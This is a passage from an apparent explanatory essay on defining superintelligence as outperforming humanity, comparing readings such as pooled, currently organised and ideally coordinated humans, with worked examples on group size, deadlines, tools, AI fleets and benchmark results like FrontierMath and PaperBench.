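We could remove this limit too, and imagine that everyone instantly reads, understands and remembers what everyone else knows, so the chemist already knows what the nurse saw. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem comes close to assuming this. Every member of their teams remembers every observation and message, and Pynadath and Tambe mention "cognitive burden" only as something a richer model could include. Without that burden, and with a shared goal, humanity is effectively one mind with eight billion pairs of hands.

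If ideal coordination means that humanity thinks as a single mind, the bar is much higher on any task that depends on combining scattered knowledge. Like Aguirre's picture of ten brilliant people fused into one, this goes beyond organising the same people. Google DeepMind's "well-coordinated" collective presumably consists of people who still have to read each other's reports.

### Can anyone measure a bar that nobody has reached?

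The main objection to this reading is that nobody will ever see ideally coordinated humanity, so there is nothing to compare the AI with. If someone claims that an AI has beaten it, a sceptic can always reply that a better organisation of eight billion people would have won. Under the other readings, we can compare the AI with the best expert's exam results, the combined results of separate efforts, or the record of what humanity has achieved as actually organised.

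We usually can't measure this bar exactly, but we can often find lower and upper bounds for it, and sometimes those are enough to settle whether the AI has won.

The ordering proof gives lower bounds. Ideally coordinated people could at least match anything that a person or group has achieved with the same time and tools. An AI that loses to the best expert, to pooled separate efforts or to an existing institution therefore also loses to ideally coordinated humanity. In the FrontierMath competition, eight teams solved a combined eight problems and o4-mini-medium solved five. The model would also have lost to the forty participants if they had been perfectly organised, although we don't know how many problems they could have solved.

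One source of upper bounds is the task itself, since many tasks have a maximum score. At the 2025 programming finals, the 139 teams solved 11 of the 12 problems between them, so the same 417 students would have solved 11 or 12 if they had coordinated ideally. OpenAI's system solved all 12, so it at least tied with them. Nobody knows whether it beat them, because the students might have solved Problem C in five hours by working together.

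Human bodies set limits too. People need about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, and no committee is faster than its fastest member. A machine that reacts in a hundredth of a second therefore beats every organisation of people at this. The same reasoning works for mental arithmetic. If nobody can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in less than a second, eight billion people can't do more than eight billion such multiplications a second, and one modern graphics chip does trillions. (If the people may use computers as well, this limit disappears.)

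Even someone who thinks the merged mind is too generous to be the benchmark can use it to set an upper bound. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem implies that a team can never do better than it would if everyone knew everything, so if we can calculate what a merged mind would achieve, we know that no real team can do better. In the bicycle business, that limit is £4,167 a day. The managers can earn £3,542 without any messages, so if messages are possible but expensive, the ideal bar is between £3,542 and £4,167. A rival pair of managers who earned £3,400 from the same deliveries would be below the bar. If they earned £3,900, we couldn't say without knowing what messages cost.

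Engineers compare real engines with the perfect heat engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. No real engine is as efficient, but the comparison shows how much room is left for improvement. Carnot's limit can be calculated from just two temperatures, but there is no such formula for the best possible organisation of humanity.

For open-ended work, the bounds can be too far apart to be of much use. In cancer research, the lower bound is what today's laboratories achieve, and the only obvious upper bound is a cure for every cancer. If an AI did twice as well as today's laboratories, we would have to settle the dispute over whether poor organisation or the difficulty of the work holds science back before we could say whether better-organised scientists would have matched it. Experiments with better ways of running laboratories could raise the lower bound but couldn't reduce the upper one.

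## Which group size, deadline and tools must be stated, and what may the AI side use?

With a perfect plan, the 100 villagers were certain to find the ring, but that depended on their number, the hour of daylight and a search speed of one plot an hour each. If only 30 villagers searched, still with perfect coordination, they would have a 30% chance of finding it in one hour and a 60% chance in two. With metal detectors that cover a plot in 15 minutes, the same 30 would be certain to find it within an hour.

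The machine needs limits too. A machine that searches 50 plots an hour beats the 30 villagers searching by hand but loses to the 30 with metal detectors. If the villagers get two hours, the machine wins only if it can keep searching after the first hour. So anyone who claims that an AI beats humanity has to state how many people take part, how long they have, what tools they use, and what the AI may use.

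### A year and eight billion people

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale that includes time and the number of people. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would beat them at recognising objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at writing a new operating system. A one-year AGI would beat them at "basically everything", because people can almost always divide longer projects into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole.

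Ngo added the number of people, n, to his scale to describe superhuman systems. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. He wrote that he typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Setting n to 1 doesn't reproduce the original scale, because beating any human is harder than beating most experts.

If n is 100, "any group" includes the best 100 people for the job, but if n is eight billion, the only group is everybody. "Any" can then refer only to different ways of organising them, and Ngo didn't specify one. If the eight billion carry on much as they do now, the bar for designing a better battery is a year's progress by the world's battery laboratories. If everyone drops their current work to follow the best possible plan, the bar is presumably much higher.

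### Tens of thousands of experts with the tools of 2010

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives a fuller specification. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper compares the system with the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it recruited from the entire human population.

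The organiser can recruit anyone but needs only the right people for each task, such as chemists for a battery and lawyers for a tax code. The result can come from "the best individual or an optimally-sized group", so a bad committee can't lower the benchmark below what its best member could do alone. For example, if one woman plays better chess than any team, her level of play is the benchmark. The ordering proof uses the same principle.

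Genewein and colleagues also specify that the AI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and other cultural products, such as textbooks, available in 2010. They chose the headcount to match a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The group can be whatever size works best, so the headcount is a maximum, and an organiser may use only one expert. The AI should also do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

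| | Ngo | Genewein and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 8 billion | tens of thousands of experts |
| Time for the people | 1 year | 10 years |
| Tools for the people | not specified | those of 2010 |
| Coordination | "working together" | "well-coordinated" |
| Time for the AI | not specified | a tenth of the people's time, or less |

Neither bar is always higher. Suppose the task is to count the world's trees by hand, and there are three trillion. At ten seconds a tree, eight billion people need about an hour, ignoring travel. A group of 30,000 experts would need more than 30 years without sleep, so they would run out of time. But the 30,000 can find out whether a drug prevents strokes over five years, while the eight billion can't because they have only a year.

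The drug trial is also a problem for the requirement that the AI be ten times faster. If people need five years to follow the patients, the AI gets six months, and however intelligent it is, it can't collect five years of follow-up data in that time. Genewein and colleagues accept that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed have to wait for physical experiments. Perhaps "virtually all" leaves room for such exceptions, or the AI could predict the result from existing data.

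### Why the human side's tools need a date

The 2010 limit keeps the benchmark from getting harder as people get better tools. Without it, people could, in the extreme case, build a superintelligence to do the task. No AI could then beat humanity, because humanity could always use an equally good AI.

According to Genewein and colleagues, tens of thousands of people starting with 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. That seems likely, because far more people worked on chips, software and AI after 2010, and they needed more than ten years to produce the models of 2026. It isn't certain, though, because the real researchers were not ideally coordinated, and many spent those years on approaches that didn't work.

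The 2010 technology cutoff closes the loophole only when combined with the limits on group size and time. If the same experts had fifty years, or if eight billion people joined them, they might well build a superintelligence from that technology. Ngo's version has no cutoff date. If the people may use the latest tools, the loophole opens gradually as AI improves, because at some point eight billion well-organised people could finish building a superintelligence within a year.

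Fixing the tools at 2010 has the same drawback as Bostrom's fixed date: an AI can meet the benchmark without outdoing the people of its own time. A biologist with a laptop can now use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, to predict a protein's shape. The experts with 2010 tools would have to work out the shapes in a laboratory or invent a similar program. An AI that predicted the shapes of a million proteins might beat all of those experts without doing anything the biologist couldn't do.

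### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI would count as superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of humans. This test needs neither a deadline nor a date.

Suppose an AI finds 90 of the 100 faults in a large computer program. People find 40 without the AI and 95 with it. The AI easily beats people working without it, but it fails this test because their knowledge of how customers use the program helps find five more.

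An AI that passes must also be at least roughly as good as the people are by themselves, because they could always ignore it, so their best result with it can't be worse than their best without it. Genewein and colleagues think this test could be quite a bit harder to pass than their main one if people can keep improving on an AI's work well after it has become superintelligent. The test also deals with the problem of tools in the opposite way, by giving people the AI under test rather than denying them superintelligence.

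They rejected this definition because it invites a misunderstanding. Even if people could add nothing to an AI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people want, so humans would be far from obsolete. This is mainly an objection to the name. A more practical problem is that people need time to learn to work with an AI. A group might add nothing after a week with the AI but a lot after a year, so the test needs a deadline after all.

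### One copy or a whole fleet

If the human side may include thousands or billions of people, it matters whether the AI side may use more than one copy. Ngo deliberately set this question aside, but suggested that the principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power that the AI needs. He expected this not to matter in most cases, because he thought an AI that can do a task at all can almost always do it with a negligible fraction. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow many copies, writing that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances.

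*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI much better than humans "in all capacities", including those that matter for science, the economy and war. The definition doesn't specify whether the humans compete one at a time or together, or whether the AI is one system or many.

*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a blog post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this second gap. It argues that AIs which are individually no smarter than a capable person could together be a superintelligence. If someone copied the brain of a person who is clever and good at working in large teams, and ran billions of the copies on computers at 100 times human speed, the copies could plausibly make centuries of scientific progress within years, and would probably soon surpass humans in all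 capacities. If developers can build AIs as clever and cooperative as that person, a fleet of the same size and speed should do about as well. The fleet would then meet MIRI's definition, although each AI in it is only at human level. The post also argues that such a fleet probably wouldn't kill everyone, but the point about definitions doesn't depend on that.

This argument depends heavily on speed. A billion copies at 100 times human speed do 100 billion years of work in a year, more than twelve times as much as eight billion people working constantly. At human speed, they would do only an eighth as much as the people. Speed also helps when steps must be done in order, since each copy gets a century of thinking time every year.

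One reply is that a fleet is not a single AI. The post calls this a semantic quibble, because developers already run many instances in parallel to solve one problem. I think that is right, at least for this benchmark. Humanity is not a single mind either, so it would be odd to let only humanity compete as a group.

A better reply is that extra copies don't help with every task. According to the post, a fleet might be worse than some people at reflecting on its own goals, but the book's definition allows for this because it covers only "almost every" kind of task. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives a more ordinary example, in which a company the size of Microsoft takes up the board game Go in 2010. The company could pick out its strongest player, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that person and would lose to the world champion. Similarly, a million copies of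 an average player would probably play at about that player's level.

However, the copies may have advantages that employees lack. An AI's owner can buy faster computers, but a company can't think faster than its staff because, as Arbital puts it, "speed does not parallelize". The owner could also spend the money on one larger mind instead of more copies. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that one fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, since it can do the parts of a job one after another without explaining them to anybody. The possible exception is work that benefits from a variety of approaches, though a fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

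People can also easily overestimate how well the copies would cooperate. One commenter on the blog post pointed out that language models left talking to each other for a long time drift into strange talk about spirals and "the void". The post's author suggested adding fresh copies that read only the last few messages and steer the others back to the subject, but thought the AIs might still go in circles. Other commenters thought a fleet could fail in many new ways even if each member were reliable on its own. They were mainly concerned about safety, but repeatedly losing track of the task would also keep a fleet from designing a good battery.

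Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful about coordination. They suggest that an AI chief executive might talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers. But human groups also gain from having members with different skills, and the researchers say it is an open question how much a fleet of copies of one model could gain in a similar way.

Like humanity, an AI fleet can be treated as pooled, organised as it is now, or ideally coordinated. Comparing an ideally coordinated fleet with humanity as it is now organised exaggerates the AI's lead, while comparing a fleet organised as well as its developers currently manage with an ideally coordinated humanity understates it.

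### Repeated attempts by AI

We know most about fleets whose members work separately, because researchers often run a model many times on the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted how many problems two OpenAI systems solved at least once as the number of attempts rose:

| Attempts at each problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
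| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

Pooling attempts helps the AI side too, but each doubling of their number adds less than the one before. If all the problems had been equally hard for GPT-5 and its attempts had been independent, eight attempts would have solved 94% of them. GPT-5 solved fewer because its attempts kept solving the same problems. The human teams in Epoch's competition also fell short of this calculation, for the same reason.

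Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems, however often it tried. To check, it gave the model another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that none of the 32 runs had solved, and the model solved none of them. GPT-5 might still solve them with more attempts. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 132 attempts would all fail about 88% of the time.

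Combining different models helped more. Together, all the runs that Epoch had collected, from several developers, solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14. Epoch attributes this to ChatGPT Agent being the only one of these systems that could search the web. If so, one extra tool helped more than many extra attempts, which is a good reason to list the AI's tools as carefully as the people's.

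These figures also allow a fairer look at the human competition, where Epoch had objected that pooling gave people eight attempts to the model's one. Twenty runs of o4-mini together solved 33% of the full benchmark, up from 19% for the single run Epoch had reported earlier. The eight teams' adjusted score was 52%, but the same adjustment had put the model at 37%, nearly twice its real score. If it inflated the teams' score in the same proportion, their true score is about 27%, lower than that of the twenty runs. I wouldn't call this a win for the model, because it had twenty attempts and the teams had eight, but it shows that the result can depend on how many attempts each side gets.

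### Match the two sides or report the difference

The fair rule is to give both sides the same time, budget, number of attempts and help with checking answers, and to report any difference that remains. There will nearly always be some difference, because matching one of these can prevent matching another. Suppose an expert charges £100 an hour and spends 24 hours on a problem, while each attempt by an AI costs £40. With one attempt each, the human side spends 60 times as much as the AI side, but if both sides spend £2,400, the AI gets 60 attempts and the expert gets one.

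*PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of AI research papers, shows how much the deadline matters. For four of the papers, three people worked separately, and the best attempt counted as the expert score. They worked part-time, and after a week only the best of the three continued, for up to three more weeks. OpenAI's model o1, which ran for 36 hours, was ahead at first, perhaps because the people were still reading the paper, but they overtook it after 24 hours of work. The model is long out of date, so we can't infer much about current AI from the 24-hour figure. But reporting only the 12-hour result would have given a different winner from reporting only the 36-hour result.

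Two sides that work the same number of hours can also take different amounts of calendar time. A model can work for 36 hours without a break and finish the next day, while a part-time researcher may need weeks to put in the same hours. Calendar time is the right measure if the task is to stop an epidemic, but working time is probably fairer if we want to know who is better at research.

The result of a comparison at equal cost will soon be out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AI fleet that loses to a group of experts on an equal budget could win a few years later with the same model, because the budget would buy more copies.

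GPT-5's 46% and the human teams' pooled score both rely on an answer key to pick out the right attempts, so comparing them is fair in this respect. Comparing either score with that of a side that had to choose a single final answer would not be fair.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report tests of their models in chemistry and biology, already covers some of this. Under it, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what time and resources they had. Developers should also report important differences between the human and model tests, for example if the people answered only questions in their own field. If a human comparison isn't feasible, they should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as earlier models' results or a summary of expert opinion.

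Nobody can test eight billion people, so any comparison with all of humanity needs a substitute, but the substitute can still be specific. For example, a company might claim that 10,000 copies of its model, with a month and $1 million of computing, would design a better battery than 10,000 well-coordinated chemists with a month and the laboratories of 2025, if each side submitted one design. At $8,000 a month each, the chemists would cost $80 million, and the company should report the difference in cost too.

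## Which tasks must an AI win under each reading, and by how much?

With a headcount and a deadline, we can calculate how far apart the three readings are on different tasks. Suppose the human side is a profession of 10,000 equally able engineers who have one year. "Humanity as organised" then means whichever of them work on a task today, under their present managers. Here are five invented tasks:

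- Find an alloy that survives inside a fusion reactor. A year's work gives one engineer a 0.1% chance of finding one, and a simple test shows whether an alloy works. Today 200 engineers are looking.
- Survey 10,000 bridges. Each survey takes one engineer a year, and today's budgets pay for 8,000.
- Forecast the cost of a tunnel. Nobody can check the forecast until the tunnel opens. Today 200 engineers make such forecasts.
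- Build a control system for a national railway. It has 1,000 linked parts, and each part takes one engineer a year.
- Solve twenty research problems in order. Each takes about a year, and nobody can even state the next problem without the answer to the one before. Today 200 engineers work on them.

No arrangement of the engineers finishes the control system or the twenty problems within a year. Every reading would score zero on both tasks under a strict deadline, so the table shows completion times instead.

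| Task | One engineer | 10,000 working separately | As organised today | Ideally coordinated | What an AI mainly needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alloy (chance of success) | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 18% | over 99.9% | quality, or many varied attempts |
| Bridges (surveys done) | 1 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | volume |
| Tunnel (typical error) | 32% | 10% | 14% | 10% or less | quality |
| Control system (time to finish) | about 1,000 years | about 1,000 years | about 4.5 years | about 2.5 years | coordination among copies |
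| Twenty problems (time to finish) | 20 years | 17.5 years | 20 years | 15 years | speed |

### The alloy and the bridges

The alloy figures come from the pooling formula. If all 10,000 engineers search, the chance that they all fail is about one in 22,000. Ideal coordination can barely improve on those odds, but it can match them with fewer people. If there are 1,000 plausible families of alloy, one of which works, and each takes a year to test, then 1,000 engineers can test one each and be certain to find it in a year. The other 9,000 can be sent to look at bridges.

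An AI with a 50% chance of finding the alloy beats the 200 engineers looking for it today by a wide margin, but loses to the whole profession under either of the other readings.

The AI's owner could also run 10,000 copies of a model that is only as good as an engineer. This works only if the copies fail independently, which GPT-5's repeated attempts at FrontierMath did not. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small open models. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right on only 54% of the problems. Letting the copies read each other's answers and revise their own produced a gain of 26.5 percentage points in teams of two and 26.6 in teams of 30. Part of that gain probably came from the chance to reason, since the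 copies had to answer before explaining in the first round. These models are far weaker than today's best, but copies of a better model also share any blind spots it has.

Shared blind spots matter less for the bridges because the task doesn't depend on one lucky success. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book on managing software projects, that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. An AI that produces one superb bridge survey a year loses badly to the whole profession, but an AI that surveys bridges only as well as one engineer wins by running 10,001 copies for a year, or 101 copies at a hundred times human speed.

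The table assumes that each engineer surveys a different bridge. If the engineers chose at random, as the villagers without a plan chose plots, they would cover only about 6,300 bridges.

### A forecast that nobody can check

The tunnel forecast is a different kind of task, because the best way to pool separate forecasts is usually to average them. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves any error that everybody shares. If b is the shared error, σ the typical size of the personal errors, and N the number of independent forecasters, the average squared error of the pooled forecast is

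b² + σ²/N.

Suppose all the engineers learned from the same textbook and therefore underestimate the cost by 10%, and their personal errors are typically 30%. One engineer's typical error is then 32% (the square root of 10² + 30²). Averaging 10,000 forecasts reduces it to 10%, and averaging ten billion wouldn't reduce it further.

Today's 200 forecasters would also have a typical error very close to 10% if they worked independently, but they read each other's reports. If their personal errors have a correlation of ρ, N forecasters are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, the 200 are equivalent to fewer than ten, and their typical error is 14%. The ideal organiser would keep them apart until they had written down their numbers, and might then ask some of them to look for mistakes in the textbook.

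An AI beats the whole profession here if its own shared error is below 10%. Running more copies does little to get it there. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked their models for rough estimates of physical or demographic quantities. About 87% of the squared error was common to all copies of a model, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the official answer 32% of the time, and the average of 30 copies did so 33% of the time. At least one of the 30 copies came that close on 57% of the questions, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key. A team of five different models did better than its members, presumably because the models made different mistakes.

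### A thousand linked parts

Ten thousand engineers working separately can make 10,000 parts in a year, but the parts won't fit together into the railway system because nobody agreed on how the signals should communicate with the points. An engineer who wanted a working system would have to build all of it herself, which would take about a thousand years.

Talking takes time too. Brooks noted that if every part of a project has to be coordinated with every other part, n workers need n(n − 1)/2 separate conversations, or 499,500 for 1,000 workers. If each pair needs four hours together, each engineer spends about 4,000 hours, or two working years, in meetings, and a part that would otherwise take her one year takes three.

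An ideal organiser would divide the system into 20 sections of 50 parts and decide early how the sections connect. Most engineers would need to talk to only 49 others, which takes about 200 hours, so the parts would be ready in 1.1 years. The engineers would also need a specification first and a test of the whole system afterwards. Brooks's rule of thumb was to spend a third of the schedule on planning, a sixth on coding, a quarter on early testing and a quarter on testing the complete system. If an engineer's year on a part covers both coding and early testing, planning adds 0.8 years and the final test adds 0.6. The total is about 2.5 years for the ideal organisation and 4.5 for today's. The rule came from ordinary projects, so perfectly organised engineers might need less time.

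The other 9,000 engineers can't speed up the work much, because the number of people who can usefully work at once depends on the number of independent parts. Bringing them in late would be worse. Brooks describes three people who have four months to finish a job and are a month behind after two months. If their manager adds two more people, one of the original three has to spend a month training them, and the team has to divide the work again. The job still finishes as late as it would have without them.

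AI fleets face the same problem and have not been very good at solving it. *Silo-Bench* (2026) compared a single AI agent that had all the information from the start with teams of agents that had to exchange it. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate. On the harder tasks, teams of fifty lost 80% to 100%. Larger teams also communicated less densely, even though they needed to communicate more.

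Whether a team of AI agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the type of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same computing budget for each side. On financial analysis that divides neatly into parts, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning game where each move depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. Using a team also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks by itself. The equal budget is a strict condition, though, because an owner who can afford 1,000 copies of an AI can run them without taking computing time away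 from the first.

Better organisation can help a fleet of AI agents even if the underlying model doesn't improve. *SquidAgent* (2026) is a scheduler that estimates, for each layer of a project, whether agents will save more time by working in parallel than they lose by explaining things to each other. If not, it runs the steps one after another. Across nine tasks, it was 2.2 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

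The AI's owner could also avoid the coordination problem by using one very fast copy. To win, that copy would have to build all 1,000 parts itself, doing about 1,000 years of engineering in under 2.5 years, which requires more than 400 times human speed. If the owner instead used 1,000 copies that coordinated as well as ideally organised people, each would need to be only slightly faster than a human engineer.

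### Twenty steps in order

Extra people can speed up the twenty research problems only by racing to solve each one. Suppose each problem takes an engineer between 9 and 15 months, depending on luck, with every length equally likely. An engineer working through the series alone needs 20 years on average. Under ideal coordination, all 10,000 engineers work on the same problem, and the first to solve it tells the others. Each problem then takes almost exactly 9 months, and the series takes 15 years.

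Engineers who work separately can't share answers, so each has to solve all twenty problems. Nobody is lucky on all twenty, so even the fastest of the 10,000 takes about 17.5 years. Today's 200 researchers, racing to solve each problem, would be nearly as fast as 10,000. But if publishing each answer takes three months, they lose almost all the time they saved and finish in just under 20 years.

So an AI that is as good as one engineer and a third faster matches the best that 10,000 people can do. To finish within the original one-year deadline it would have to be 20 times as fast as an engineer. Running more copies barely helps, for the same reason that hiring more engineers doesn't. (As with the drug trial, thinking faster doesn't help much if the steps are year-long experiments.)

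Bostrom's forms of superintelligence roughly match these rows. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises them, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster, which is what the twenty problems require. A collective superintelligence is especially good at work that splits into parallel parts, such as the bridges. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't, and might notice what is wrong with the tunnel textbook.

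### Where the choice of reading matters most

The bar is similar under every reading for the bridges (8,000 or 10,000 surveys) and for the twenty problems (between 15 and 20 years). Someone who claims that an AI outdid the whole profession at either task hardly needs to specify which reading they mean.

The control system produces the widest gap between engineers working separately and a well-run team. Any AI that finished it within a century would beat 10,000 engineers working separately, even if it took 40 times as long as the team. The alloy produces the widest gap between the profession as it is now and the profession under ideal coordination, because 98% of the engineers currently work on something else. Ideal coordination helps there mainly by assigning more engineers to the problem, and they don't need to cooperate while working on it.

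The same real task can fall into more than one row. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of team personality, uses a research team proving a theorem as an example of a task where the team performs as well as its best member. That is right if the theorem needs one clever idea. If the proof needs twenty lemmas, each suggested by the one before, the task belongs with the twenty problems. If the proof runs to a thousand pages and every chapter uses the others' definitions, the task is closer to the railway control system.

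### No single unit for the lead

How far an AI is ahead of the best expert depends on how the lead is measured, though people who ask usually want one number. The AI with a 50% chance of finding the alloy is 49.9 percentage points ahead of an engineer with a 0.1% chance, or 500 times as likely to succeed. It is also worth 693 engineers, who would have a 50% chance between them. If the AI's chance rises to 99%, it becomes 990 times as likely to succeed as an engineer, nearly double the earlier ratio. But it is then worth about 4,600 engineers, more than six times as many as before.

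The ratio of success rates also has an upper limit. If an engineer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the alloy, an AI can be at most 1,000 times as likely to find it, because its chance can't exceed 100%. If an engineer's survey catches 98% of dangerous cracks and an AI's catches 99%, the AI catches only about 1% more cracks but misses half as many, and people who drive over the bridge probably care more about the missed cracks.

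When the success rate an AI must beat is close to 100%, time is often a better measure. If each day of searching is equally likely to succeed, the 10,000 engineers have a 50% chance of finding the alloy within 25 days, while today's 200 need about three and a half years to have the same chance. An AI that usually finds it in a week is faster than either group, even though its chance over a full year is no better than that of the 10,000 engineers.

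How much speed extra workers can substitute for depends on the task. In the forecasting model described below, having a hundred times as many coders is worth about the same as having coders who work ten times as fast. For bridge surveys, having a hundred times as many workers is worth the same as having workers who are a hundred times as fast. For the twenty problems, adding any number of workers helps less than doubling the speed of the existing ones.

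Percentiles have a different defect in that they don't measure how far ahead an AI is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a 2023 Google DeepMind scale whose top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of skilled humans. An AI slightly better than everybody and one a thousand times better would both get the top grade.

### The AI Futures Project's doubled gap

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, measures the lead against the differences between people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines ASI as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If s stands for skill, then

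s(ASI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median)).

An August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still forecasts when this milestone will arrive.

The result depends on the scale for s. The project measures s in standard deviations, estimating what fraction of people an AI would outperform and converting that percentile with a bell curve. An AI that is better than everyone has no percentile among existing people, so the project imagines drawing more people from "parallel Earths". If the best researcher is one in a thousand, she is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the AI has to be at about 9.3. Even if everybody on every Earth were a trained researcher, we would have to search more than ten billion Earths to find one person that good.

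We can turn this into an output multiple for one skill, which the project calls research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and to learn from those experiments. The project has a parallel milestone for AI researchers, with the same doubled gap. In the August update, one of its forecasters raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median researcher does, from 3.7 times to 4. The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Since going from the median to the best multiplies taste by 4, going twice that distance beyond the best multiplies it by 4 × 4. The AI must therefore be 16 times as good as the best researcher and 64 times as good as the median. Under the old estimate, it would have had to be about 14 times as good as the best.

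The same definition would set a much lower bar on an ordinary scale. If the median researcher scores 1 and the best scores 4, the gap is 3, so an AI twice that gap above the best would score 10, or 2.5 times the best researcher's score. If we measure the gap in the logarithm of taste instead, the AI would need 16 times the best researcher's score.

The required margin also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the best person is 5 standard deviations above the median of everyone who could train for a job. The AI then needs to be 15 above that median. If the profession admits only people above 3, its median member is at about 3.2, the gap between that member and the best person is 1.8, and the AI needs to reach only 8.6. More selective hiring would therefore lower the bar for the AI. The project avoids this by defining the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SATs,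 the American university entrance tests, if they had all trained for the task.

The definition doesn't work for the 10,000 equally able engineers. The gap between the best and the median is zero, so twice the gap is also zero, and any lead would satisfy the definition.

The doubled gap also measures the lead over one person. If an AI were 16 times as likely as an engineer to find the alloy, its chance would be 1.6%, far below the 18% for today's 200 engineers combined. The AI would need 13 independent copies to overtake them and about 620 to match the whole profession. An AI with the required lead in skill can therefore still lose to humanity combined if its owner runs only one copy.

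The project deals with volume separately, in a lower milestone for an AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, this AI must be able to automate 95% of American remote jobs. It only needs to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. If there were 30 million remote jobs, that would be the output of three million workers. If it could survey bridges from drone footage, such an AI would produce 300 times as much as the 10,000 engineers, even if it were no better than the best of them.

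The "superhuman coder", an older milestone that the project used for *AI 2027*, had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies each. That is 900 times the original labour, at the best coder's standard, if the work splits perfectly. The copies are nearly useless when twenty steps must be done in order, but the speed alone would cut 20 years of such work to eight months.

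### When the experts are not equally good

Real engineers differ in ability. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are stars with a 5% chance of finding the alloy in a year, and the rest have about a 0.05% chance. The average is still 0.1%. If they all work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still over 99.9%, but the best expert's chance has risen from 0.1% to 5%.

For the profession as organised, the chance of success now depends almost entirely on which 200 people work on the problem. If they are a random selection, it is still 18%. If they include all 100 stars, it is over 99%, nearly the same as under the ideal organisation. If the stars all went into finance, it is about 10%. An AI with a 50% chance would beat the 200 people in the first and third cases and lose to them in the second, even though the profession as a whole has the same talent in all three.

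The readings gave nearly the same result for the bridges, but they can also differ there if the engineers are unequally skilled. Suppose half the engineers can do one and a half surveys a year and the other half only half a survey. Working separately for a year, the fast engineers finish one survey each and the slow ones finish none, for a total of 5,000. If they can hand over unfinished surveys without losing time, they finish all 10,000.

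The control system can't be finished until its slowest part is done. Suppose making a part takes anywhere from 6 to 18 months, depending on the engineer. An organiser who can pick the best 1,000 of the 10,000 engineers has all the parts in a little over seven months. A manager who hires 1,000 at random waits almost 18 months for the last one. Copies of an AI generally avoid this problem because they have the same skills, but if the model is bad at making one of the thousand parts, every copy will be bad at it too.

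On the twenty problems, differences in skill can remove a group's advantage. When each problem took an engineer 9 to 15 months and luck caused the differences, coordinated engineers finished five years ahead of any one of them working alone. If skill causes the differences, and the same engineer is always the fastest, she solves every problem in 9 months and finishes alone in 15 years. The other 9,999 can't make her faster, so an AI that beats her also beats the whole group.

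## Which reading suits forecasts, definitions and risk arguments?

The choice among the three readings depends on what the comparison is for, because a reading that works well in a forecast may be useless in a law.

### Elon Musk's two dates

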